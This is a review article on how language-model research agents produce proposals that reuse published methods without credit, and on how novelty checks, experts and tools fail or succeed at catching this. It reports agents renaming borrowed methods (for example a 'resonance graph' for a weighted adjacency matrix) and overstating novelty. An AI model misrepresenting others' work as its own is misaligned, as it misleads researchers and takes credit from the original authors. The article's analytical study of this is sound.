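# Disguised plagiarism in research proposals written by language models

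## The 2024 claims of novelty and how the systems checked them

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) reported in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* that experts told to look for copying traced 12 of 50 AI-generated research documents to earlier papers that the documents did not credit. The automated novelty checks in the systems that produced those 12 documents had not filtered them out.

Research agents are software systems, built on language models, that carry out steps of research such as proposing ideas, running experiments or writing papers. They often start by writing a research proposal, which states a problem, a motivation, a method and a plan of experiments. During 2024, several groups built research agents and reported that the agents' ideas were new. If such a report is wrong, a student can waste months carrying out a proposal that repeats a published method, and if the student publishes the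 result, the people who had the idea first lose the credit.

### Plagiarism without copied words

Research ethics has long treated taking ideas without credit as plagiarism, as well as copying sentences. The US Office of Research Integrity's *Plagiarism of ideas* defines plagiarism of ideas as taking someone else's explanation, theory, hypothesis or other idea, "in whole or in part, or with superficial modifications", without crediting the person who had it. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the federal misconduct rule for research with US public health funding, covers ideas, processes and results as well as words. Its definition, reprinted on CustomsMobile's *Plagiarism* page, exempts the limited reuse of stock phrases for a commonly used methodology, so two papers may describe a standard procedure in nearly the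 same words.

Idea plagiarism means presenting another person's idea or method as one's own without credit, whether or not any wording matches. A proposal that renames every component of a published algorithm but keeps the steps in the same order would qualify.

Rediscovery differs from plagiarism because the researcher reaches a known idea without taking it from the earlier work, through bad luck or a poor search. What the Office of Research Integrity calls unconscious plagiarism, or cryptomnesia, falls between the two. An author encounters an idea, forgets having encountered it, and later believes it is new. The Office's example is George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord", the subject of a 1976 court case over musical elements of an older song by the Chiffons.

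Language models make these distinctions hard to apply. The earlier paper may have been in the model's training data, a search tool may have just returned its abstract, or the model may have assembled the same method from common components. A reader who compares the proposal with the paper can establish that the methods match and that the credit is missing, but usually can't tell how the model arrived at the idea.

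### The Stanford comparison

The best-supported claim of novelty came from Stanford University. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared proposals from a language model with proposals from researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They limited the proposals to prompting, which means getting better results from a model by changing its instructions, because such projects need little computing power. They also set seven topics within prompting, including factual accuracy, coding and work in many languages.

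Forty-nine researchers from 26 institutions wrote one proposal each. Most were PhD students, with an average of 12 papers. They had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. They received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for the five ideas that reviewers scored highest. The team matched each human proposal with one from the model on the same topic, so that neither side could gain by picking more fashionable subjects. Si also chose 49 proposals by hand from the model's output, to see how good the best of it was. Si's selection and the software's own ranking shared 17 proposals, which leaves 81 different AI proposals in the study.

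To hide who wrote each proposal, the team had both the human writers and the AI fill in the same template. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in one uniform style, and Si checked that each human proposal had kept its content. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time, no better than chance. The reviewers were 79 researchers from 32 institutions, 24 of whom had also written proposals, though nobody reviewed their own. They wrote 298 reviews, scoring each proposal from 1 to 10 on novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall merit.

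Human proposals averaged 4.84 for novelty, the model's top-ranked proposals averaged 5.64, and the set that Si picked by hand averaged 5.81. Both AI sets scored significantly higher than the human proposals (p < 0.01). The differences stayed significant when the team averaged each idea's reviews before comparing, and when it compared each reviewer's scores for AI proposals with the same reviewer's scores for human ones. The AI proposals scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that difference was not statistically significant.

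On the review form, a score of 5 meant that an idea differed from existing ones but not by enough for a new paper, and a 6 meant that the differences were probably enough. The average AI proposal scored higher than the average human one but still fell a little short of publishable. The human ideas were not their writers' best work either. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in the top 43% of ideas they had worked on, close to the middle. Reviewers also disagreed a good deal. Si and colleagues used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarter of the ideas, then checked the result against the other half. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 71.9% for papers on language models at a large AI conference.

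Despite this, the result became the standard reference for AI novelty, and *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* appeared at ICLR 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea, written by either a human or a language model. After execution, the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The experiment tested how good the ideas were in practice, but left open where they had come from.

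### The AI Scientist

A month before the Stanford paper, *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) presented a research agent of the same name that also carries out its proposals. The agent starts from a small working machine learning program, generates ideas for changing it, edits the code, runs the experiments, writes up the results as a conference paper and reviews the paper. Each paper cost under $15 to produce. The team tried the agent on image-style generative models, small language models and "grokking", the sudden late jump in accuracy that some neural networks show on unseen examples.

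*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, described the system and a more autonomous version of it. By then, one of its manuscripts had scored above the average acceptance threshold at a conference workshop with a 70% acceptance rate, and the team had withdrawn it as planned. The team kept the 2024 literature filter, and the paper lists among the dangers of automated paper-writing the chance that such systems will "repurpose the ideas of others without giving proper credit". Sakana AI, the Tokyo company behind the project, watermarks the system's papers so that readers know a machine wrote them, but the watermark does not credit an earlier author whose method appears under a new name.

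### From a topic to a ranked proposal

Gupta and Pruthi later used the Stanford pipeline's code to generate most of the documents in their study. The model throughout was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024.

The model first searches for papers on a given topic in Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. It can search by keyword, look up a particular paper or fetch a paper's reference list, and each command depends on the results of earlier ones. The search stops at 120 papers. The model then scores each paper from 1 to 10 on whether it fits the topic, reports experiments and might inspire new projects.

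The model then writes 4,000 seed ideas for every topic, each a short sketch of a possible project. The prompt contains worked examples that the team condensed from real papers, the titles of all the ideas so far, and a request not to repeat those ideas. In half of the cases, it also contains the titles and abstracts of ten papers drawn at random from the top 20 search results. Si and colleagues added the abstracts to make the ideas more varied. As a side effect, the model wrote about half of the seed ideas with descriptions of ten published methods in its prompt.

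Most of the 4,000 turn out to be the same few ideas over again. To remove the repeats, the pipeline converts each idea into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and falls as they diverge. The pipeline treats two ideas as duplicates if their similarity is above 0.8. In one idea, the model narrowed or widened its confidence interval step by step. In the most similar idea, the model restated its confidence at checkpoints. The pair scored 0.70, so the pipeline would keep both. It keeps only about 5% of the seed ideas, or about 200 per topic. This check compares generated ideas only with each other, so it would keep an idea that closely matched a published paper unless the model had already generated that idea.

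The model expands each surviving idea into a full proposal with a title, problem statement, motivation, method, step-by-step experiment plan, test cases and a fallback plan. It then compares the proposals in a five-round Swiss-system tournament. In each round, the model pairs proposals with similar scores and gives a point to the better one in each pair.

Si and colleagues chose this ranker by testing it on 1,200 real conference submissions converted into the same proposal format. When shown one accepted and one rejected paper, Claude 3.5 Sonnet picked the accepted one 71.4% of the time. This is decent evidence that the ranker tends to give higher ranks to the sort of work reviewers like. But that would include a good paraphrase of an accepted paper, and the tournament had no penalty for paraphrasing.

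### The literature-search check

Only one step compares the proposals with published work. It is a literature-search check that Gupta and Pruthi call Semantic Scholar Augmented Generation (SSAG). They describe it as the last of the six steps, while Si and colleagues, in an appendix, place it right after the expansion into full proposals.

The model generates a Semantic Scholar query from the proposal. The results go back into the prompt, and the model uses them to generate the next query, until it has done ten rounds or collected 100 papers. It scores the papers for relevance to the proposal and keeps the top ten. It then compares the proposal with each of these papers separately to judge whether the two are substantially the same. The proposal is discarded if the model finds a match with any of them.

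Si and colleagues discarded about 1% of proposals for failing either the novelty check or a separate feasibility test, which ruled out, for example, proposals that needed more hardware than a university lab has. At 200 proposals per topic, that is about two per topic.

A rejection rate that low could mean that nearly all the ideas were new, or that many were old and the check missed them. Distinguishing these possibilities requires testing the check on proposals whose source is already known. Gupta and Pruthi later ran such a test, and the check caught between half and two thirds of the proposals.

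Even without a trial, there is some reason to doubt the design. If the search leaves the source paper out of the final ten, the comparisons cannot find it. Each comparison also involves only one paper, so a method combined from two or three papers could pass all ten because no single paper contains all of it.

The AI Scientist has a looser version of the same check. Its prompt tells the model to be "a harsh critic for novelty" and lets it search Semantic Scholar over several rounds, ten by Gupta and Pruthi's count, with the ten best results and their abstracts coming back each time. The model is to declare an idea novel if, after enough searching, it has found no paper with significant overlap. When the search comes up empty, in other words, the idea passes. Lu and colleagues ran the system with four different models and counted the ideas that got through:

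| Model | Generative models | Language models | Grokking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 51 | 50 of 52 | 47 of 51 |
| GPT-4o | 41 of 51 | 44 of 52 | 51 of 51 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 42 of 51 | 37 of 52 | 46 of 51 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31 of 51 | 41 of 52 | 36 of 51 |

Each model graded its own ideas, which Lu and colleagues warned makes the rows hard to compare. Llama 3.1, which wrote the worst papers of the four, also rejected the largest share of its ideas. Its ideas may have been less original, or it may have graded more strictly; the counts are consistent with either explanation. Lu and colleagues also noted that language models tend to overrate the novelty of an idea, and that their system sometimes had trouble finding and citing the most relevant papers, which the novelty check depends on.

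### What the reviewers had to do

That left the human reviewers as the last safeguard. In the Stanford study, the review form encouraged them to search online and told them to count everything that had appeared before July 2024 as existing work. Anyone who gave a low novelty score had to name similar papers. In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewer linked to existing papers to explain why a method was not new.

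However, the form required only two or three sentences of explanation from a reviewer who scored an idea as highly novel, and no account of any search. Reviews took 32 minutes on average, including the time to read a proposal of around a thousand words and justify five scores. An 8 could therefore come from a reviewer who had searched hard and found no precedent, or from one who had never come across the idea before.

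Si and colleagues wrote in their remarks on ethics that the origins of AI-generated contributions were becoming harder to trace. But they asked their reviewers how novel each idea seemed, and assigned no one to assume that a proposal came from an existing paper and search for that paper.

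## The 2025 expert search for copied methods, and the objections to it

Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to presume that each document was plagiarised and to look for the work it came from. The experts often spent more than an hour on one document, about twice as long as the average Stanford review took.

### The documents and the experts

Fourteen of the 50 documents were examples that the builders of research agents had already made public: four proposals from Si and colleagues, and ten papers that Lu and colleagues had used to demonstrate The AI Scientist. Gupta and Pruthi generated the other 36 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the Stanford code. They chose twelve topics by asking the experts what they worked on. Pruthi's talk slides, *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*, list the topics, which include machine translation, speech processing, formal proof generation and ways to reduce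 hallucination (a model's tendency to state falsehoods as fact).

To save money, they had the model write 500 seed ideas per topic instead of 4,000. The model repeats itself more the more ideas it writes, so this still left 138 distinct ideas per topic, compared with about 200 in the original. They kept the ranking and the literature-search check, so every new proposal had passed that check before an expert saw it.

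Twelve experts each received five proposals in their own field and scored three of them. One of the twelve and a thirteenth expert assessed the 14 showcased documents. Gupta and Pruthi recruited all 13 experts through professional networks, from five universities and two industrial labs. About 70% were PhD students or recent graduates. The experts were asked to consider only papers available by April 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data ends.

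Experts scored each document from 1 to 5 for its similarity to earlier work. For each score of 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi emailed the source paper's authors and adjusted the score based on their reply. The last column below shows the results of this check.

| Similarity score | Meaning | All documents | Documents with a reply from source authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one-to-one onto methods in one or two earlier papers | 9 | 7 |
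| 4 | A significant part of the method mixes pieces of two or three earlier papers | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | Decent similarity to existing methods, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance, mostly new | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely new | 2 | 0 |

Scores of 4 and 5 count as plagiarism. Source authors confirmed such a score for 12 documents, or 24%. Another six documents scored 4 or 5, but Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the source authors to check those scores. Including them brings the total to 18, or 36%. The experts judged only two documents wholly original.

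The experts' form labelled a 5 "Direct Copy", which here means a copy of the method. A 4 is harder to judge, because plenty of honest research combines two or three earlier methods and says so. Gupta and Pruthi count a 4 as plagiarism because the documents included no credit for the borrowed parts. When a peer reviewer asked why they had not used an established scale, they replied that they knew of none, and that a 4 corresponded to what is commonly called mosaic plagiarism.

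### How far the counts go

Gupta and Pruthi did not report how many documents the experts first flagged, but the number can be worked out from the published table. The last column adds up to 18 documents, all of which an expert had first scored 4 or 5. Adding the six cases in which source authors did not reply gives 24, nearly half the sample. Source authors upheld 12 of the 18 cases they replied about.

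If the unreachable authors had upheld the same two thirds, they would have confirmed four of the remaining six documents, bringing the total to 16 of 50, or 32%. The 36% figure is right only if every unanswered accusation was correct, which is unlikely given how the answered ones turned out, and the 24% figure is right only if none was.

Fifty documents is also a small sample. By the Wilson formula, the 95% confidence interval around 12 of 50 runs from roughly 14% to 37%. The actual uncertainty is greater, because the formula assumes the documents were drawn at random from everything the agents could produce, and these included showcase pieces and proposals that experts had picked from a longer list.

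Five of the 14 showcased documents (36%) were among the 12 upheld cases, compared with seven of the 36 new ones (19%). With so few documents, a difference at least this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time (p = 0.28 on Fisher's exact test), so it is not evidence that the showcased work was worse. Still, the showcased documents did no better than the new ones, even though their builders had chosen them for display. This counts against the suspicion that Gupta and Pruthi got their result by generating unusually bad proposals. Of the four examples that Si and colleagues had published, one scored a 5 and another a 4.

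### The resonance graph

One of those four examples is the proposal "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification". Gupta and Pruthi use it as a case study of skilful plagiarism and trace it to *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun.

Both documents describe a way to estimate how uncertain a language model is about its answer by having it answer the same question several times. If the answers agree, the model is probably certain, and if they differ, it is probably guessing. The two methods correspond as follows.

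| Step | *Generating with Confidence* | The "semantic resonance" proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sample several answers to one question | Generate several lines of reasoning about one problem |
| 2 | Score the similarity of every pair of answers | Have the model score how well every pair of lines of reasoning fits together |
| 3 | Enter the scores in a weighted adjacency matrix | Attach the scores to the links of a "resonance graph" |
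| 4 | Calculate uncertainty from the graph | Calculate uncertainty from the graph |

The third step contains the renaming. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points, some or all of them linked. In a weighted graph, each link has a number called its weight, which here is the similarity of two answers. A weighted adjacency matrix is the same graph written as a table. Each point has a row and a column, and the cell where one point's row meets another's column contains the weight of the link between them.

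Suppose that a model gives three answers, A, B and C. A and B are nearly the same, with a similarity of 0.9. C is the odd one out, at 0.1 from A and 0.2 from B. Each answer has a similarity of 1 with itself, so the matrix is

*W* =
(1, 0.9, 0.1)
(0.9, 1, 0.2)
(0.1, 0.2, 1)

One of the measures that Lin and colleagues proposed adds up all the entries, divides by the square of the number of answers *m*, and subtracts the result from 1:

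*U* = 1 − (sum of all entries of *W*) / *m*²

The entries here add up to 5.4, so *U* = 1 − 5.4/9 = 0.4. Three identical answers would give *U* = 0, and *U* rises as the answers become less similar.

The proposal's "resonance graph" connects lines of reasoning, with weights that score how well they fit together. Those weights, written as a table, are a weighted adjacency matrix. Pruthi uses the two terms in the slides to show how models reinvent terminology. "Resonance" sounds like a new concept, perhaps borrowed from physics, and a reader who doesn't know the 2023 paper has little reason to translate it back to "weighted adjacency matrix."

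The proposal differs from Lin and colleagues' method in two ways. It compares whole lines of reasoning, while they compared answers, and it has the language model do the comparing, while they could use a smaller model trained to judge whether one statement follows from another. A researcher could reasonably test those changes, but an honest proposal would start from *Generating with Confidence* and explain what it was changing, whereas this one presents the graph as its own contribution.

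Lin and colleagues' paper came out well before April 2024, so it could have been in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's training data, though the match alone can't show that it was.

### What the peer reviewers objected to

Gupta and Pruthi submitted the study to ACL, the leading conference on language processing, where four anonymous reviewers assessed it in March 2025. Their verdicts ranged from "resubmit" to borderline award material. The area chair, who weighs the reviews, recommended it for Findings, a companion publication to the main conference, but it appeared in the main proceedings that July and won an Outstanding Paper award. The objections still matter because several bear directly on the 24%.

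Three reviewers worried about confirmation bias, because experts told to presume plagiarism may see it where it isn't. Gupta and Pruthi compared the task to finding bugs in software, where people who assume that a program has bugs find more of them, and others can then confirm objectively that the bugs are real.

The analogy holds for the search but less well for the confirmation. A programmer can confirm a failure by running the code, but no such test can show that two methods are the same, and deciding how much overlap amounts to copying takes judgement. Gupta and Pruthi relied on the source authors' judgement, and one reviewer pointed out that these authors might be biased too. Someone who receives an email asking whether a machine has copied their work has an interest in saying yes.

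The source authors lowered the experts' scores by one point for six of 18 documents (33.3%) and by two or more points for four (22.2%). Six of the ten lowered scores fell below the threshold for plagiarism, and the other four must have gone from 5 to 4. So the reviewers were right to worry about the experts, who scored too high more often than not. But the source authors did not simply approve the experts' scores, and the 24% counts only the documents that still met the threshold after their corrections.

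Another reviewer suggested mixing in proposals known to be original. This would have been a good test, because the share of originals that the experts flagged would have measured their bias directly. Gupta and Pruthi called the suggestion excellent and offered to print the two documents that had scored 1. Those two can't measure the bias, because the only evidence that they are original is the judgement of the same experts the test is supposed to check.

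### Who did the rating

A single expert rated each of the 36 new proposals. The reviewer who objected to this was not satisfied by the reply, and argued that each proposal needs two or three independent ratings when source authors change more than half of the scores. Gupta and Pruthi agreed that more raters would have meant fewer corrections, but added that they would probably also have found more plagiarism, so 24% should be read as a lower bound.

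The argument that 24% is a lower bound has some merit. Gupta and Pruthi contacted source authors only about documents that experts scored 4 or 5, so if an expert missed the source paper and gave a document a 2, nobody checked it again. More raters might have found some of those papers, and the source authors would still have rejected many of the false alarms. The lower bound therefore depends on trusting the source authors. If they were too quick to recognise their own work, the true rate could be below 24%.

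Gupta, one of the 13 experts, read ten of the showcased documents in the early, exploratory stage of the research and scored six of them 4 or higher. Gupta and Pruthi disclosed this in their reply to the reviewers and said they had checked all six with the source authors and adjusted the scores. Still, Gupta had the most at stake in the hypothesis and supplied a good part of the evidence from the showcased documents. The simplest remedy is to exclude all 14 showcased documents, which weakens the finding but does not overturn it. That leaves seven cases among the other 36 documents, or 19%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 35%.

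The experts could choose three proposals out of five, which is a further source of bias because they may have picked the ones that reminded them of something. Gupta and Pruthi accepted this criticism. They had allowed the choice because language processing has so many narrow specialties that even an expert in a topic may not know the literature behind every proposal on it. The experts left 24 proposals unread. Even if none of those contained a copied method, the rate for the new proposals would be about 12%, since source authors recognised a method as theirs in seven of the 60.

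One reviewer also objected that 40 of the 50 documents came from a single research agent, and that its use of retrieved papers may encourage copying. Gupta and Pruthi answered that nearly all such agents search the literature, that the Stanford prompt includes an instruction not to copy or build on the retrieved papers, and that the claims of novelty were about agents of this kind. This is a convincing defence of testing the Stanford agent, since that agent had produced the best-known novelty result. It gives less support to conclusions about agents with a different design, or about what a language model would propose without retrieved papers.

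### The missing human control

The most damaging objection was that the experts read no proposals by human researchers. People also reuse old methods without credit, sometimes without knowing it, and an expert who spends an hour looking for overlap might find it in many human proposals. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether 24% is unusually high or fairly normal for research proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi called the concern valid and built a substitute in the short time allowed for replies. Pruthi explains in the slides that the study's experts had read only AI-generated research, but experts regularly review human papers anyway, so old peer reviews should contain traces of any plagiarism they noticed. The pair took reviews from PeerRead, a public collection of conference papers and their reviews, and had a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extract the reviewers' concerns about plagiarism.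 They told the model to report what the reviewers had claimed without judging the papers.

Concerns equivalent to a 4 or 5 turned up for 0.8% of 123 papers from ACL 2017, 1.8% of 499 from NeurIPS 2017, 5.3% of 19 from CoNLL 2016 (one paper) and 6.3% of 349 from ICLR 2017. Together, these come to about 33 of 990 papers, or 3.3%.

The two rates are hard to compare because the two groups of readers had different tasks. The PeerRead conference reviewers had a whole paper to assess, and nobody had told them to presume plagiarism or to spend an hour searching for a source. In the Stanford study, reviewers read AI proposals under more ordinary conditions and rated them as more novel than human ones. If Gupta and Pruthi had used those reviews to measure plagiarism in AI proposals, they might also have found a low rate. In response to the worry about confirmation bias, they argued that experts miss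 copied ideas unless they are told to look for them. If so, the PeerRead reviewers must have missed many as well, and 0.8% to 6.3% is too low an estimate for human papers.

The documents also differ. The PeerRead papers were finished conference submissions, in which authors are expected to discuss and cite related work, while the Stanford template has no section for it. Some of the missing credit in the AI proposals may therefore be due to the template. Human researchers filling it in might also leave out papers that they would cite in a finished article. However, nobody asked source authors to confirm the accusations in the old reviews, and some of those accusations were probably wrong.

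In a matched control, experts would have received a mix of human and AI proposals in the same template, with the same instruction to look for sources but without knowing which proposals were which. Gupta and Pruthi said they lacked the resources for this. They also argued that their findings would matter even if people plagiarised at the same rate, because language models make plagiarism so much easier that it could overwhelm peer review. That is a good reason to care about the 12 documents, but it concerns the volume of copied work. The study did not test whether a model's proposal is more likely to be copied than a person's.

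## Why automated checks missed the source papers

To catch a copied method, an automated check has to find the source paper among millions of others and then recognise that the proposal describes the same method. Gupta and Pruthi designed a test that measures these two steps separately.

Source authors had confirmed plagiarism in 12 documents, too few to test the automated checks, so the researchers built a larger set with known sources. They took 40 papers on each of the study's twelve topics, 480 in all, from the results of the Stanford pipeline's own literature search. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to turn each paper into a proposal that disguised its origin. They chose GPT-4o because Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused requests to plagiarise.

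### Finding and judging

Both models checked for the copying under three conditions. In the first, the model had the proposal and its source side by side. In the second, it had only the proposal and whatever it retained from training. In the third, it ran the literature-search check.

| Condition | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Source supplied | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| Memory alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |
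| Literature-search check | 51.3% | 68.5% |

Both models usually detected the copying when given the source paper. From memory alone, Claude detected it in about six of the 480 disguised proposals. GPT-4o did much better, probably because it had written them.

The literature-search check succeeds only if the search finds the source and the model then recognises it. If the two steps are independent, dividing the check's accuracy by the accuracy with the source supplied estimates how often the search worked:

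Claude 3.5 Sonnet: 51.3 / 88.8 ≈ 58%

GPT-4o: 68.5 / 89.0 ≈ 77%

For Claude, the search failed to find the source paper for about 42 of every 100 copied proposals, and the comparison missed the copying in another six or seven. Gupta and Pruthi also concluded that search was the bottleneck.

Finding a source and recognising it may not be independent steps, since a light disguise makes both easier, but this matters little here. Claude failed to recognise 11.2% of the copies even when given the source. The search's success rate was therefore between 51.3%, if it found none of those sources, and 62.5%, if it found all of them. It missed more than a third of the sources, provided that Claude judged each pair the same way whether the source was supplied or found by the search. If Claude sometimes rejected a proposal because of the wrong paper, the search missed even more.

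Gupta and Pruthi also allowed the search only half as many rounds and papers as the original pipeline, so the full version might have found more of the source papers. But the test was easy in two ways. Each proposal came from a single paper, whereas a research agent may combine several, and every source paper had already turned up in a Semantic Scholar search on the topic.

A more serious limitation is that every proposal in the test was plagiarised. A check that rejected everything would have scored 100%, so the test can't show how often these checks reject original work.

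### OpenScholar and Turnitin

Gupta and Pruthi also tried two existing tools on 36 of the disguised proposals, three per topic. One was OpenScholar, which answers questions from the scientific literature by searching 45 million open-access papers by meaning and keyword. The other was Turnitin, the commercial plagiarism detector that many universities use. Neither found any of the sources. With a sample of 36, a tool's true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, but a tool with that rate would be of little use as a filter.

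The tools did hardly any better on the documents that experts had flagged and source authors had confirmed. OpenScholar suggested four or five related papers for each document but found the source paper for only one, and Turnitin found none of the source papers.

Turnitin's failure is the easiest to explain. It looks for shared wording, and these proposals described their source papers' methods in different words. The "semantic resonance" proposal, for example, replaced "weighted adjacency matrix" with "resonance graph", leaving no matching phrase to find.

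Keyword search can also miss the source paper, because the model takes its search terms from the proposal. A search for "resonance graph" won't find a paper that never uses the term. A broader search, say for uncertainty in language models, would match the right paper along with hundreds of others, and the check keeps only ten. Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, made the same criticism of the Stanford agent and The AI Scientist.

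Their own checker also searches with the full text of the idea, then ranks the results by how well they match the idea's purpose, mechanism, evaluation and application. It agreed with experts about 13% more often than existing approaches. However, the test set had only 32 ideas, and every method received the same ten papers in the comparison with the two research agents' checks, so that comparison measured the judging and not the improved search.

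### Asking the model for its sources

A simpler remedy would be to ask the model to cite its sources as it writes. Gupta and Pruthi tried this on several proposals and found that the models mostly cited a few well-known papers. They did not run a larger test because experts would have had to check every citation and identify the missing papers. They also pointed to a finding by OpenScholar's developers that 78% to 90% of the papers cited by language models without a search tool did not exist. That figure dates from 2024, but even a model that cites only real papers can leave out the one whose ideas it reused.

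A language model also has no record of which training document each idea came from. Users can't trace the ideas themselves because the training data is opaque, as *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) points out. The model generates the list of citations too, so it needs checking like the rest of the proposal.

### Searching 100,000 papers

The largest recent test of the search step came from PAN, a workshop series in which research teams compete on shared problems in text forensics. For its 2025 plagiarism task, the organisers inserted machine-written paragraphs into genuine papers. *Overview of PAN 2026* (Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) called this unrealistic and fairly easy, because simple comparisons of embeddings, which are vectors representing a text's meaning, could pick out the paragraphs. For 2026, the organisers planned to generate whole documents from one or more sources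 and have the teams find those sources.

*Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2026* (Greiner-Petter, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a task in which teams searched 100,000 scientific articles for the sources of 200 documents. The organisers had used four freely available language models to write the documents, each of which merged two, three or four related papers. Six teams made 26 submissions.

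The best system ranked 85.4% of the sources in its top ten results and 96.3% in its top 100. It used each sentence of a document as a separate query and combined keyword matching with embeddings. Single sentences worked better than longer passages, perhaps because a sentence is more likely to draw on only one source.

BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by shared words and gives rare words more weight, found 57.7% of the sources in its top ten results and 78.2% in its top 100. A modern embedding model used alone found 44.5% and 72.6%. This seems to contradict the argument that keyword search fails when the terminology is new. Greiner-Petter and colleagues explained that physics and computer science papers contain very specific terms, which often survive heavy paraphrasing, and that a long document contains many of them.

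The organisers had also selected the 200 documents partly because they contained recoverable traces of their sources. A second set of 543 documents, not selected this way, had more cases that every system missed. The best recall in the top ten on this set was 79.7%, though the winning team was not tested because it had not submitted code. Some of these documents may have kept too little of their sources to count as plagiarism.

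PAN 2026 is good evidence that better search can find disguised sources, but the test conditions were favourable. OpenScholar's database is 450 times the size of the PAN collection, and a research proposal is usually much shorter than a full paper. The original plan included authentic documents with no source to find, but all 200 documents in the main test were deliberately plagiarised, so the test can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate.

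### Searching with several vocabularies

*OpenNovelty* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name for peer reviewers, meant to improve both steps. The system extracts a paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions. It writes a search query for each, then rewrites each query twice in different academic vocabulary, giving 6 to 12 queries per paper. In one example, the searches returned 2,328 results, which the system filtered to 73 papers.

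A language model then compares the full text of the submission with each paper retrieved for its contributions. To report that an earlier paper undermines a claim, the model must quote matching passages from the submission and the earlier paper. Software checks that the quotations are real, and the system withdraws the finding if they aren't. This protects authors from invented accusations, but it also means the system misses some real overlap.

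Zhang and colleagues ran OpenNovelty on more than 500 ICLR 2026 submissions, but not on proposals written by research agents. They had not yet measured how many relevant papers it finds, and planned to build a benchmark from peer reviews to do so. They warned that overly specific terms can still skew the search, and that finding no conflicting paper does not prove a claim is new.

### What a strict check rejects

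Overlap is harder to judge when it is partial. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, published 1,381 research ideas with related papers and human novelty scores from 1 to 5. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, on these ideas and found that the models tended to choose scores in the middle.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, measured false alarms, which Gupta and Pruthi's test could not measure. They took 95 papers that appeared after their judging model's training data ended, and had a language model disguise each in four ways. Each check compared the 380 proposals with a small pool of papers, first with the source included and then without it. The checks also judged 400 machine-generated ideas that researchers had later carried out at least in part. Rejecting one of these counted as a false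 alarm.

| Check | Copies rejected, source in pool | Copies rejected, source removed | Later-realised ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford agent | 380 of 380 | 359 of 380 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist | 380 of 380 | 91 of 380 | 51.8% |
| OpenNovelty-style | 379 of 380 | 38 of 380 | 11.5% |
| CoI-Agent | 368 of 380 | 31 of 380 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 of 380 | 18 of 380 | 1.5% |

The Stanford check caught every copy, but it also rejected nearly everything else, whereas the original pipeline discarded only about 1% of its proposals. Liu and colleagues used the same procedure under quite different conditions. They replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and supplied papers chosen for their closeness to the proposal. The 96% rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how the 2024 version behaved.

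CoI-Agent is another research agent. ClaimNov, Liu and colleagues' own check, splits a proposal into separate claims, finds the most similar claims in earlier papers, and rates how fully they cover the new ones. A model then gives a final verdict based on all of this. When the model instead read only the eight closest abstracts, false alarms rose from 1.5% to 11.8%.

These results mostly test how well the checks judge the papers they are given, because the pools for the disguised papers held at most 20 papers. When Liu and colleagues enlarged the pools to about 200, ClaimNov caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised proposals, down from 35. The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Human annotators confirmed as new only 28 of the 45 later-realised ideas they checked, so some rejections were probably correct.

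### When the model already has the paper

Finding the source doesn't guarantee that the model will credit it. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write proposals with one of two papers in the prompt, either one that had already established the proposal's central contribution or one that was only on the same topic. Across three experiments, supplying the paper that had established the contribution did not clearly reduce unsupported claims of novelty overall.

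Human annotators then read 175 proposals written by language models that had been given the relevant paper. The model acknowledged that the paper was relevant in 137 proposals, but correctly credited it with the contribution in only 61. In 71 proposals, the model presented some other part of the design as the proposal's contribution, and in 37 of those, the same paper already covered that part.

RINI (Research Idea Novelty Inspection) is a method for correcting such claims. It links statements in the proposal to passages in the earlier paper, checks whether that paper already contains any of the differences the proposal claims, and makes at most four small edits. One proposal had presented a way of scoring search results without crediting its source, an existing system called ColBERT. RINI changed the text to credit ColBERT and kept the planned experiments.

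Du and colleagues compared three ways of revising 240 proposals that needed correction. A model revising without the earlier paper succeeded in 11.7% of cases. When it was given the paper and told explicitly that the paper had established the contribution, it succeeded in 39.1%. RINI succeeded in 72.2% with the same information. The annotators did not know which method had produced each revision, but only one person judged each.

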